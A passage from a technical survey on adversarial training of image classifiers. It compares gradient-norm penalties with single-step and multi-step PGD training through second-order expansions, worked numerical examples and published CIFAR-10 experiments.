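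They also have an exact result for linear classifiers at $p = 1$, and it makes a sharp contrast with the vanishing logistic penalty. For the logistic loss the worst case is the clean loss plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, at any budget, with no $\sigma(-m)$ in front. The attacker gets there by leaving nearly all the data alone and moving a tiny share of it very far, out to where the loss rises at full slope. If every example has $m = 10$ and $\varepsilon\|w\|_* = 12$, this attacker raises the average loss to about 12, against 2.13 for the attacker with a separate limit on each example. So a plain penalty on the weights answers a different and much stronger threat. (Under squared loss the $p = 1$ attacker can do infinite damage, because the slope has no upper limit.)

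Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, prove the matching formula for the shift of the solution. Let $M$ be the mixed derivative, the matrix that describes how the input gradient changes with the parameters, and let $u(g)$ be the perturbation of size one that gains the most, so that $g\cdot u(g) = \|g\|_*$. Then for small budgets

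$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon\,A^{-1}\,\big(\mathbb{E}\|g\|_*^{q}\big)^{\frac1q-1}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|_*^{q-1}M^\top u(g)\big]$$

Everything after $A^{-1}$ is the parameter gradient of the penalty. The theorem requires $1<p<\infty$, a twice continuously differentiable loss with limits on its growth, and an invertible $A$. The input gradient must also be non-zero on almost all the data, or the mixed derivative must be zero wherever the input gradient is zero. Setting $q=1$ gives the elementary shift for ordinary adversarial training, although the theorem does not cover $p=\infty$. It also does not cover perfect fits, where the gradients are zero but the mixed derivative is not.

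For linear regression with $p = 2$, the weights move by $-\varepsilon\,r_{\text{rms}}\,D^{-1}u$, where $D$ is the average of $xx^\top$, $r_{\text{rms}}$ is the root-mean-square residual, and $u$ is $\mathrm{sign}(w)$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks or $w/\|w\|_2$ for $\ell_2$ attacks. Take two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 0.1, a weight of 2 on each, a root-mean-square residual of 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The first weight falls to 1.95 and the second to 1.5. The second falls more because its feature varies less, so shrinking its weight by a given amount harms the fit less but protects equally well against the attack. Bartl and colleagues compared the formula with exact solutions on 2,000 simulated observations of ten features and found a very close match.

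### Adversarial training as ridge regression with a moving weight

These results describe where training ends. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, follows the whole course of training for linear regression under $\ell_2$ attacks, with Gaussian inputs, a very large number of features, and stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. Let $R$ be the expected clean loss. The residuals are Gaussian with variance $2R$, so their average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{2R}$, and averaging the exact adversarial loss gives

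$$R_{\text{adv}} = R + c\,\sqrt{2R}\,\|w\|_2 + \tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2, \qquad c = \varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}$$

With $\rho = \|w\|_2/\sqrt{2R}$, the size of the weights relative to the typical residual, the gradient is

$$\nabla R_{\text{adv}} = (1+c\rho)\,\nabla R + \Big(\varepsilon^2+\frac{c}{\rho}\Big)w$$

This is the gradient of ridge regression, with the learning rate multiplied by $1+c\rho$ and a ridge weight of $(\varepsilon^2+c/\rho)/(1+c\rho)$. Every term with a $c$ comes from the first-order penalty, and the $\varepsilon^2$ comes from the second-order term.

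At a budget of 0.1, the ridge weight is about 0.80 early in training from small weights, when $\rho = 0.1$. It falls to 0.083 at $\rho = 1$ and 0.0012 at $\rho = 100$, where the model fits almost perfectly and the effective learning rate is nine times the nominal one. The first-order penalty contributes most of the direct pull on the weights until $\rho$ reaches about 8, after which the second-order term contributes more. The first-order penalty also raises the effective learning rate, and this effect keeps growing as the fit improves.

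Sabelli proves that if $\rho$ converges, the weights converge to the ridge solution with the limiting ridge weight. If the limiting ridge weight were 0.083, training would keep 92% of the true coefficient along a direction where the inputs have variance 1, and 11% along one where they have variance 0.01. Ridge regression with the same time-varying learning rate and ridge weight follows nearly the same path as adversarial training throughout. The average updates agree exactly, and their random parts differ only by a term of order $\varepsilon^2$.

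When the targets have no noise, ordinary least-squares training approaches its solution steadily at any constant learning rate below a fixed limit, because every example's gradient is zero at the solution. At the adversarial solution, individual examples still have nonzero gradients that point in different directions. The largest learning rate that guarantees progress falls to zero there, so no constant rate guarantees a steady approach. The ridge weight also depends on $\rho$, which changes as the model learns, so a user who wants to imitate the path of adversarial training cannot fix the weight in advance.

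## One training step, expanded to second order in the budget

The direction of the worst attack depends only on the weights in a linear model, but in a deep network it also depends on how the loss curves around the input. The direction matters because a training step uses the gradient of the attacked loss with respect to the parameters, and two attacks that reach nearly the same loss can produce different parameter updates. To first order in the budget, the gradient-norm penalty gives the same update as adversarial training. At second order, it omits a curvature term and a term that arises because the worst perturbation bends away from the input gradient. Single-step training under an $\ell_2$ budget includes the curvature term but usually omits the other.

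The small-budget expansions and numerical examples here are direct calculations from Taylor's theorem, not published results, except where they carry an author's name.

### The terms of the update

Take a perturbation $\delta$, expand the attacked loss in powers of $\delta$, and differentiate each term with respect to the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta) = \nabla_\theta L + M^\top\delta + \tfrac12\nabla_\theta(\delta^\top H\delta) + O(\|\delta\|^3)$$

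The first term is the clean gradient, and $M$ in the second term is the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the parameters. In the third term, $\delta$ is constant and only the input curvature $H$ varies with $\theta$.

Under an $\ell_2$ budget, write $n = g/\|g\|$ for the direction of the input gradient. The single-step attack is $\delta=\varepsilon n$, so the first-order term is $\varepsilon M^\top n$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the norm penalty is

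$$\nabla_\theta\,\varepsilon\|g\| = \varepsilon\,\frac{M^\top g}{\|g\|} = \varepsilon M^\top n$$

The two are identical. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, both are $\varepsilon M^\top\mathrm{sign}(g)$ if no entry of $g$ is zero. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, derive the penalty's gradient in the same form for both norms.

This first-order term helps to explain an odd result in *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The method combines three parameter gradients: one at the clean input, one at the attacked input, and one at the attacked input with the weights also perturbed. The coefficients must sum to one but may be negative, and the method chooses them by measuring how each gradient changes the margin on attacked inputs. On CIFAR-10, the coefficient $\beta$ on the clean gradient soon turned negative in nearly every batch.

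To first order, such a combination equals the clean gradient plus $(1-\beta)\varepsilon M^\top\mathrm{sign}(g)$, plus an effect from the perturbed weights. Setting $\beta=\tfrac12$ gives the weight of $\varepsilon/2$ that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found for an equal mix of clean and attacked loss. A negative $\beta$ gives a weight above $\varepsilon$, so subtracting the clean gradient acts like a larger budget. In one setting, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD to 59.0%, from 56.5% with the weight-perturbed gradient alone, but lowered clean accuracy from 82.6% to 81.2%. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, also fell, from 51.1% to 50.7%.

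### How the worst $\ell_2$ perturbation bends

At the worst point on the sphere of radius $\varepsilon$, the input gradient must point straight outwards, because otherwise moving along the sphere would raise the loss further. Near $\delta=\varepsilon n$, the input gradient is approximately $g+\varepsilon Hn$. The part of $\varepsilon Hn$ that lies along $n$ changes only the gradient's length. The rest tilts it, and the worst perturbation has to tilt by the same amount:

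$$\delta^* = \varepsilon n + \varepsilon^2 b + O(\varepsilon^3), \qquad b = \frac{(I-nn^\top)Hn}{\|g\|}$$

The matrix $I-nn^\top$ removes the component along $n$, so $b$ is perpendicular to the gradient. A sideways step of $\varepsilon^2b$ therefore affects the loss only at third order, and the worst loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta) = L + \varepsilon\|g\| + \tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,n^\top Hn + O(\varepsilon^3)$$

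The single-step attack reaches the same value as the exact attack to second order in $\varepsilon$. The exact attack gains only a further $\tfrac12\varepsilon^3\|g\|\|b\|^2$ by bending. Both results require a nonzero input gradient and a budget small enough that $\varepsilon Hn$ is small compared with $g$.

In linear and logistic regression, $Hn$ is parallel to $g$, so $b=0$ and the problem never arises. It does arise in a loss with an interaction between two inputs. Suppose that near some input the loss changes by

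$$\theta_1\delta_1+\theta_2\delta_2+2\delta_1\delta_2, \qquad \theta=(1,0)$$

The parameters are the two entries of the input gradient, so $M$ is the identity matrix and the parameter gradient at the attacked input is $\delta$. At a budget of 0.1, the single-step attack is $(0.1, 0)$ and raises the loss by 0.1000. The exact worst perturbation is about $(0.098, 0.019)$, close to the predicted $(0.1, 0.02)$, and raises the loss by 0.1019. The two loss increases differ by 2%, but the parameter updates point 11 degrees apart. The budget is only a tenth of the critical ratio $2\|g\|_*/K$, so a budget can be small enough to estimate the loss well and still produce a noticeable error in the update.

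The second-order term in the loss depends only on the curvature along the gradient. The worst-case bound $\tfrac12K\varepsilon^2$, which *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) states in terms of the largest absolute eigenvalue of $H$, can therefore be far too large. In the example, the bound is 0.01, but the second-order term is zero because $n^\top Hn$ is zero.

Lyu and colleagues had made the opposite error about the same term in 2015, when they expanded the loss at the single-step $\ell_2$ attack to second order. They remarked that a general second-order term could take the form $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|g\|_*^2$, which would only duplicate the first-order penalty. But for logistic regression, the curvature $n^\top Hn$ equals $e^m\|g\|^2$, where $m$ is the margin. The curvature equals $\|g\|^2$ at a margin of zero but is about 22,000 times as large at a margin of 10, so the second-order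 term adds the most new information on the examples the model fits best.

### Treating the attack as a constant

The bend $b$ depends on the parameters, and so does the attack as a whole. In common practice, the training code ignores this: it computes $\delta$, detaches it from the computation, and differentiates the loss as if $\delta$ were a constant. Ye and colleagues, for example, do this with their PGD perturbations. Write $c$ for half the gradient of $n^\top Hn$ with respect to $\theta$ when $n$ is constant. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the terms added to the clean gradient are then:

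| Training method | Order $\varepsilon$ | Order $\varepsilon^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | $M^\top n$ | none |
| Single-step attack, constant | $M^\top n$ | $c$ |
| Single-step attack, differentiated | $M^\top n$ | $c+M^\top b$ |
| Exact worst perturbation, constant | $M^\top n$ | $c+M^\top b$ |

Single-step training with a constant attack therefore lacks the term

$$\varepsilon^2M^\top b = \varepsilon^2\,\frac{M^\top(I-nn^\top)Hn}{\|g\|}$$

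Differentiating through the attack restores the missing term. When the parameters change, $\varepsilon n$ changes at the rate $\varepsilon(I-nn^\top)M/\|g\|$, and the chain rule multiplies this rate by the loss gradient at the attacked input, $g+\varepsilon Hn$. The product of $(I-nn^\top)$ with $g$ is zero, so there is no first-order contribution, and its product with $\varepsilon Hn$ gives exactly the missing term. In the two-parameter example, differentiating through the attack gives an update of $(0.1, 0.02)$. Treating the attack as constant gives $(0.1, 0)$, and training never moves $\theta_2$ from zero while $\theta_1$ stays positive.

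The exact worst perturbation $\delta^*$ needs no such correction. By the envelope theorem, also known as Danskin's theorem, if $\delta^*$ is the unique maximiser and the budget does not depend on the parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the worst loss is the ordinary parameter gradient with $\delta^*$ held constant. When $\theta$ changes, $\delta^*$ moves along the sphere, but the loss gradient with respect to the perturbation points straight outwards at $\delta^*$, so this movement does not change the loss to first order.

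*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2021) accepts that the extra term vanishes for an attacker without a size limit, but argues that, with a limit, the term can't be dropped in general, even if the attack and the training use the same loss. This is wrong for an exact maximiser, because movement along the boundary is perpendicular to the loss gradient (under $\ell_\infty$, the coordinates at the limit stay fixed and the others have zero gradient). The argument does apply to attacks that stop short of the maximum. For a single $\ell_2$ step, the size of the omission is $\varepsilon^2M^\top b$.

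Without normalisation, holding $\delta$ constant and differentiating through the attack give different updates even at first order in $\varepsilon$. Suppose the attack is $\delta=\varepsilon g$, so that $\varepsilon$ is a step size rather than a limit on the size of $\delta$. The attacked loss is about $L+\varepsilon\|g\|^2$. If $\delta$ is held constant, the extra term in the update is $\varepsilon M^\top g$, which is the gradient of $\tfrac12\varepsilon\|g\|^2$. Differentiating through the attack doubles this term to $2\varepsilon M^\top g$, the gradient of $\varepsilon\|g\|^2$, and so doubles the implied penalty.

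Finlay and Oberman's formulation also gives the smaller penalty. Their attacker maximises the increase in loss minus a term that grows with the size of the perturbation, instead of facing a hard limit on that size. The attack $\delta=\varepsilon g$ exactly maximises the linearised version of this objective, and the subtracted term does not depend on $\theta$, so the envelope theorem applies.

### When an $\ell_\infty$ attack changes corner

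An $\ell_\infty$ budget confines the perturbation to a box, and the single-step attack moves to a corner of it, $\delta=\varepsilon s$ with $s=\mathrm{sign}(g)$. Small changes in the parameters don't change $s$, so differentiating through the attack adds nothing to the gradient. The error from treating $\delta$ as fixed appears abruptly, when a different corner becomes the worst.

For a quadratic loss, entry $i$ of the input gradient at $x+\delta$ is $g_i+\sum_jH_{ij}\delta_j$. No entry of $\delta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the sum can change $g_i$ by at most $\varepsilon\sum_j|H_{ij}|$. If

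$$|g_i| > \varepsilon\sum_j|H_{ij}| \quad\text{for every } i$$

then no entry of the gradient changes sign anywhere in the box. The loss then keeps rising as each coordinate moves towards its limit, and the single-step attack is exact. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If no diagonal entry of $H$ is negative, the maximum is always at a corner, and the diagonal can be left out of the sum because $\delta_i^2=\varepsilon^2$ at every corner. Even when the attack is exact, the penalty still misses $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2s^\top Hs$.

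The condition almost never holds for a large image. Among 150,528 pixel gradients, some will be so close to zero that a minute budget could reverse them. But a wrong sign on a nearly flat coordinate costs little. For a quadratic loss, the single-step attack falls short of the true maximum by at most

$$2\varepsilon\sum_i\max\Big(0,\;\varepsilon\sum_j|H_{ij}|-|g_i|\Big)$$

What matters, then, is the total excess over all coordinates, not whether any single coordinate fails.

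A loss that changes by $\delta_1-0.05\,\delta_2+\delta_1\delta_2$ has gradient $(1,-0.05)$ and an interaction of strength 1, so the condition fails on the second coordinate once the budget reaches 0.05. The single-step corner $(\varepsilon,-\varepsilon)$ raises the loss by $1.05\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$, and the corner $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ raises it by $0.95\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$. These increases are equal at $\varepsilon=0.05$, and the second is larger above that budget. At a budget of 0.2, the first-order estimate is 0.21, the single-step attack achieves 0.17, and the true maximum is 0.23. The attack falls short of the maximum by 0.06, which equals the bound.

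The parameter update suffers more than the loss estimate does. If the parameters are again the two gradient entries, the single-step update at a budget of 0.2 is $(0.2,-0.2)$ and the exact one is $(0.2,0.2)$, at right angles to it. The penalty's update is the same as the single-step one. Gradient descent on either would push the second parameter from $-0.05$ up towards zero, which lowers the penalty's estimate from 0.21 to 0.20 but raises the true worst-case increase from 0.23 to 0.24. (In deep networks, single-step training at larger budgets can collapse altogether.)

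A multi-step attack corrects the sign. With steps of 0.1, PGD first moves to $(0.1,-0.1)$. The second gradient entry is now positive, at $-0.05+0.1=0.05$, so PGD starts increasing the second coordinate. It passes through $(0.2,0)$ and $(0.2,0.1)$ and reaches the true maximum at $(0.2,0.2)$ on the fourth step.

Corners also make it hard to estimate how an attack depends on the parameters. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) detaches a PGD perturbation with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10/255, then estimates its dependence on the parameters from finite differences between perturbations. The difference is zero if both perturbations are at the same corner, but a coordinate that changes sign between them jumps by $2\varepsilon$ however small the parameter change, so a small change gives a very large estimated slope. PGD may also leave coordinates inside the box, where finite differences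 work better.

### Multi-step attacks turn towards the top curvature

The $\ell_2$ expansion shows how much of the missing term a multi-step attack recovers. Suppose that $m$ equal, normalised steps just reach the budget. Each step follows a gradient that has tilted in proportion to the distance already covered, and adding up the tilts gives

$$\delta = \varepsilon n+\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\varepsilon^2b+O(\varepsilon^3)$$

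An attack that reaches the boundary in one step has none of the bend, as before, and even one that takes infinitely many steps to get there has only half of it. The rest must come from further steps along the boundary. Each of these steps, with its projection, multiplies the remaining error by $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. If each step is a quarter of the budget long, an attack that starts at the clean input first reaches the boundary after four steps, with 37.5% of the bend, and has about 84% after ten.

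For stronger attacks, Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, solve for the perturbation in closed form. Their attack adds $\alpha$ times the current input gradient at each step, with neither normalisation nor projection. Let $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $H$, and let $\gamma_i=g\cdot v_i$ be the gradient's component along $v_i$. If the input gradient changes linearly with $\delta$, each step multiplies the perturbation's component along $v_i$ by $1+\alpha\lambda_i$ and adds $\alpha\gamma_i$. After $m$ steps, this gives their first theorem, apart from a remainder for higher-order effects:

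$$\delta^{(m)} = \sum_i\frac{(1+\alpha\lambda_i)^m-1}{\lambda_i}\,\gamma_iv_i$$

Their second theorem lets the steps become infinitely small and numerous while the total $\beta=\alpha m$ stays the same:

$$\hat\delta = \sum_i\frac{e^{\beta\lambda_i}-1}{\lambda_i}\,\gamma_iv_i$$

For small $\beta$, every fraction is close to $\beta$, so the perturbation is nearly parallel to the gradient. As $\beta$ grows, the component along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the others exponentially. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10 and 1, and the gradient's components along their eigenvectors are 0.1 and 1. At $\beta=0.1$, the perturbation's components are 0.017 and 0.105, so it still mostly follows the gradient. At $\beta=0.5$ they are 1.47 and 0.65, and at $\beta=1$ they are 220 and 1.7.

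An attack with a hard $\ell_2$ budget also turns in this way. The exact maximiser of the quadratic expansion has components $\gamma_i/(\mu-\lambda_i)$, where the multiplier $\mu$ is above every eigenvalue and falls towards the largest one as the budget grows. *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (2022) defines its attack as this maximiser. By contrast, *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) preconditions the gradient with a Newton solver, which divides each component by its eigenvalue and so weakens the large-eigenvalue components that the maximiser strengthens. With the eigenvalues above, the maximiser at $\mu=11$ has equal components of 0.1, while the Newton direction has components of 0.01 and 1.

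Cheng and colleagues assume in their theorems that the attack does not significantly change which ReLU units are switched on. The network's output scores are then linear in the input, and the curvature of the loss comes only from the softmax and cross-entropy. They concede that switching is too chaotic to analyse, but support the assumption with experiments on sixteen ReLU networks, in which the predicted perturbations fitted the measured ones well. In VGG-11, AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on MNIST, the sizes of the perturbation and the input gradient grew roughly exponentially with the number of steps.

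The assumption restricts how the perturbation can turn more than is apparent from the theorems. With a single output score, as in binary classification, $g$ and $Hn$ both point along that score's input gradient, so $b=0$ and the perturbation never turns. With ten classes, the gradient and all the curvature lie in a space of at most nine dimensions, and the perturbation can turn only within that space. Any other bending in a ReLU network comes from units switching, which the assumption excludes.

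In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, training with perturbations computed from a fixed activation pattern matched three-step PGD training up to relative $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.02, but matched 40-step training only up to 0.012. It fell behind at larger budgets. This suggests that the approximation holds over a smaller range when the comparison is with a stronger attack, although the experiment does not test Cheng and colleagues' formula directly.

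Cheng and colleagues also ignore the budget, because people often train on weak attacks that have not reached it. But in the common CIFAR-10 setting, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255, a coordinate that keeps moving in one direction reaches its limit within four steps. To represent $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they rescale the unconstrained perturbation. This is reasonable for a weak $\ell_2$ attack, but a weak $\ell_\infty$ attack follows $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ rather than $g$. If the gradient's entries are Gaussian, the cosine between the two is only about 0.8.

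Their analysis of training uses the single-score case, where the perturbation grows without changing direction. Let $a$ be $\beta$ times the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score, times the squared norm of the score's input gradient. The attack then multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to the score by $e^a$. They conclude that adversarial training exponentially strengthens the influence of a few low-confidence examples with large gradients. Their formula for the effect of training on the score's input gradient had an average relative error of about 0.097 across the sixteen networks.

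The exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely, because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1. At a margin of zero the slope is already 0.5, so an attack can at most double it, whereas $e^a$ at $a=2$ would multiply it by 7.4. The imbalance is still plausible at small budgets, where $e^a$ is about $1+a$ and the unnormalised attack amounts to a squared gradient penalty, which acts mostly on examples with large gradients. Cheng and colleagues find that normalising the perturbation reduces the imbalance.

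### Sharper curvature in parameter space

A penalty on the input gradient also changes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters change, which limits the learning rate. Differentiating $\varepsilon\|g\|$ twice with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\|g\|}M^\top(I-nn^\top)M+\varepsilon\sum_in_i\nabla_\theta^2g_i$$

The first term is nonnegative in every direction, and it grows as the input gradient shrinks. Xu and Zhang use a version of it to argue that driving the adversarial loss low enough requires large curvature in parameter space. They keep $M^\top M/\|g\|$ and drop the $nn^\top$ part as negligible.

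The dropped part is not always negligible. Xu and Zhang argue that, near a good fit, $M$ is approximately the outer product of the score's gradients with respect to the input and the parameters. For a single score, every column of that product is parallel to $n$, so the dropped part cancels the retained part completely. With several classes the cancellation is only partial. It is also partial in the two-parameter example, where the penalty $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$ is linear along $\theta_1$ and has curvature $\varepsilon/\|\theta\|$ along $\theta_2$, but the shortened formula gives the same positive curvature in both directions.

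For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the corresponding term in Xu and Zhang's formula contains only coordinates where the input gradient is exactly zero. At those zeros, $\|g\|_1$ has a kink, so a small parameter change can flip a coordinate of the attack and make the parameter gradient jump. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) found that perturbations computed at nearby parameter values were sometimes almost the same and sometimes dramatically different. It also found that parameter-space curvature on CIFAR-10 rose consistently with the budget.

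Xu and Zhang measured the largest curvature eigenvalues during training on CIFAR-10. In adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, these eigenvalues rose about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, after the learning rate had dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. In ordinary training, they fell close to zero once the rate reached 0.001. Under Xu and Zhang's stability condition, with momentum 0.9, the largest stable eigenvalue is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001, so each drop in the rate allows sharper curvature.

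However, these measurements do not test the proposed cause, because Xu and Zhang ignore how the attack depends on the parameters when they estimate the curvature, and the term with $M^\top(I-nn^\top)M$ comes entirely from that dependence. The measured curvature more likely arises because the network remains less certain on attacked inputs, where the cross-entropy loss has higher curvature with respect to the scores.

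Cheng and colleagues say the loss is sharper because $\delta_i^2$ adds to the curvature for the weights attached to input $i$, but in their calculation they hold the layer's clean output constant while those weights change. If the output also varies, the factor is $(x_i+\delta_i)^2$ instead of $x_i^2$. For a pixel at 0.5 and a change of 8/255, the factor is 13% higher if the attack brightens the pixel and 12% lower if it darkens it. They did find, on MNIST, that a weight change of a given size usually altered the parameter gradient much more in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

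The squared penalty avoids the division by $\|g\|$. The corresponding term in the curvature of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|g\|^2$ is $\lambda M^\top M$, which stays bounded as the input gradient goes to zero. In the two-parameter example, with $\varepsilon=\lambda=0.1$ and a gradient norm of 0.01, the curvature across the gradient is 10 for the plain penalty and 0.1 for the squared penalty. Gradient descent without momentum would need a learning rate below 0.2 for the plain penalty, but could use any rate up to 20 for the squared one.

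## Small budgets on small images: penalty and adversarial training compared

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared networks trained with the penalty to networks trained on attacks, using small photographs and an attack budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. The two were almost equally robust, which suggests that the second-order terms in the parameter update matter little in practice at this budget. The average norm of the input gradient predicted how vulnerable a network was, almost regardless of the training method. Lyu and colleagues had derived the penalty in 2015 but had not compared it with training on attacks.

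### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The images came from CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, so each input has 3,072 values. Every network had six convolutional layers with 64 channels each and ReLU activations, followed by a linear layer. Only the training method and its strength $\varepsilon$ varied. Some networks trained with a penalty on the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm of the input gradient. Others trained on an equal mix of clean images and images perturbed by single-step $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ attacks. A third group trained with seven-step PGD from random starting points, with a step size of $0.2\varepsilon$.

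Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then attacked all the networks with PGD at the same 0.5% budget. They define a network's vulnerability as the probability that some permitted perturbation changes its prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. They estimate this probability by the attack's success rate.

They plotted the average $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient, the vulnerability and the clean accuracy against training strength. In all three plots, the curve for the $\ell_1$ penalty nearly coincided with the curve for single-step $\ell_\infty$ training, and the $\ell_2$ penalty matched single-step $\ell_2$ training just as closely. The PGD curves were also very similar. A further plot of accuracy against vulnerability, which doesn't depend on how $\varepsilon$ is calibrated, showed equivalent trade-offs for the penalties, single-step training and PGD training.

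A nearly linear loss would produce this agreement with PGD. On an exactly linear loss, seven steps of $0.2\varepsilon$ from a uniformly random start would gain 91% of what one full step gains, because some coordinates start too far from their limit to reach it. A 9% difference would be hard to see in such plots.

They also tried differentiating through the single-step attack instead of treating it as a constant, and found no significant difference except a longer running time. The similar results are expected for an $\ell_\infty$ attack, since a small change in the parameters leaves the attack at the same corner of the box.

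### Putting the methods on one scale

The curves can only coincide if a given $\varepsilon$ puts the same weight on the gradient term in each method. Single-step training used an equal mix of clean and attacked images. Only the attacked half of that loss contributes a gradient term, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues weighted their penalties by $\varepsilon/2$.

To first order, the mixed loss at budget $\varepsilon$ also equals the loss from training only on attacks of size $\varepsilon/2$. At second order, under an $\ell_2$ budget, the mixed loss has a curvature term of $\tfrac14\varepsilon^2n^\top Hn$, compared with $\tfrac18\varepsilon^2n^\top Hn$ for training only on the smaller attacks, where $n$ is the direction of the gradient.

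Budgets in different norms need a conversion as well. If each of $d$ pixel values changes by about $\varepsilon_\infty$, the perturbation has an $\ell_p$ length of about

$$\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon_\infty\,d^{1/p}$$

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.005 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ budget of about 0.28. The conversion also holds constant the ratio of image length to perturbation length, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat as a rough proxy for what a person can notice. With strengths converted this way, the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ curves nearly coincided.

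The choice of norm mattered less than the researchers had expected. Apart from a common factor of one half, the penalties are $\varepsilon_\infty\|g\|_1$ and $\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2$. They are equal when all entries of the gradient $g$ have the same magnitude. If the entries are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the first penalty is about 80% of the second for any image. In the trained networks, the average $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms were almost exactly proportional, with the same slope for every training method, so lowering one lowered the other. This proportionality could fail for a network whose gradient is concentrated on a few pixels.

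### Gradient norm as a predictor of vulnerability

When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted vulnerability against the average gradient norm, the networks fell close to a single curve. They repeated the measurement with single-step attacks, with iterative attacks under both norms, and with DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary by repeatedly linearising the classifier. The measured vulnerability varied considerably between attacks, but it always rose almost linearly with the gradient norm.

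Not every penalty on gradients did equally well. They also trained networks with the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which averages the squared $\ell_2$ norm of $\nabla f_h-\nabla f_k$ over all pairs of classes, where $f_k$ is the network's score for class $k$ and the gradients are with respect to the input. At high strengths it gave a much worse trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights the classes differently:

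$$g=\sum_k q_k\,(\nabla f_k-\nabla f_c)$$

Here $q_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$, and $c$ is the correct class. A class with negligible probability contributes almost nothing, so the loss-gradient penalty acts mainly on the classes that the network might confuse with the right one. The cross-Lipschitz penalty constrains every pair equally, including pairs that no small attack could exploit. (The weighting has a cost, already visible in logistic regression: when the network is confident and right, all the wrong classes have small $q_k$ and the penalty nearly vanishes.)

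### Why vulnerability grows with image size

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to the number of inputs $d$, since an $\ell_\infty$ attacker adds up a small gain from every pixel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this leaves out the effect of weight initialisation. The random initial weights of a neuron with $d$ inputs have a variance proportional to $1/d$, which keeps signals at a stable size from layer to layer. A typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so the gradient of a single linear neuron has an $\ell_1$ norm of about $d\cdot 1/\sqrt d=\sqrt d$.

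They prove that depth does not change this. The derivative of an output score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is switched on, and zero otherwise. The weights are independent with mean zero, so the contributions are uncorrelated and their variances add.

Take a network with $d$ inputs and two hidden layers of widths $n_1$ and $n_2$. There are $n_1n_2$ paths from a given pixel. At each layer, the initial weights have variance $2/(\text{number of inputs})$, and each ReLU is on half the time, so the layer contributes a factor of one over its number of inputs. Apart from a constant, the variance of the derivative is

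$$n_1n_2\cdot\frac1d\cdot\frac1{n_1}\cdot\frac1{n_2}=\frac1d$$

The hidden widths cancel, so each entry of the gradient is about $1/\sqrt d$. The gradient's $\ell_2$ norm therefore does not depend on $d$, while its $\ell_1$ norm grows like $\sqrt d$. At a fixed change per pixel, the first-order gain $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$ grows like $\sqrt d$ under either norm. In the $\ell_2$ case, the growth comes from the equivalent budget, which scales like $\sqrt d$.

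The proof covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks at initialisation. It assumes that whether a ReLU is active does not depend on the weights, and it excludes residual connections. The result also does not hold for networks with average pooling, because the fixed pooling weights are smaller than the random ones. After training, networks with average pooling were more robust than networks with strided or max-pooling layers, but by less than the theory predicted.

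Training destroys the independence of the weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the scaling in a second experiment. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds inputs without adding information. They then trained separate eight-layer networks with various strengths of PGD. With weak PGD training, the average gradient norm on test images still grew linearly with $\sqrt d$. Between 32 and 256 pixels per side, $\sqrt d$ rises eightfold. Stronger PGD training reduced the slope and eventually removed the dependence on size, but accuracy also began to fall at that point.

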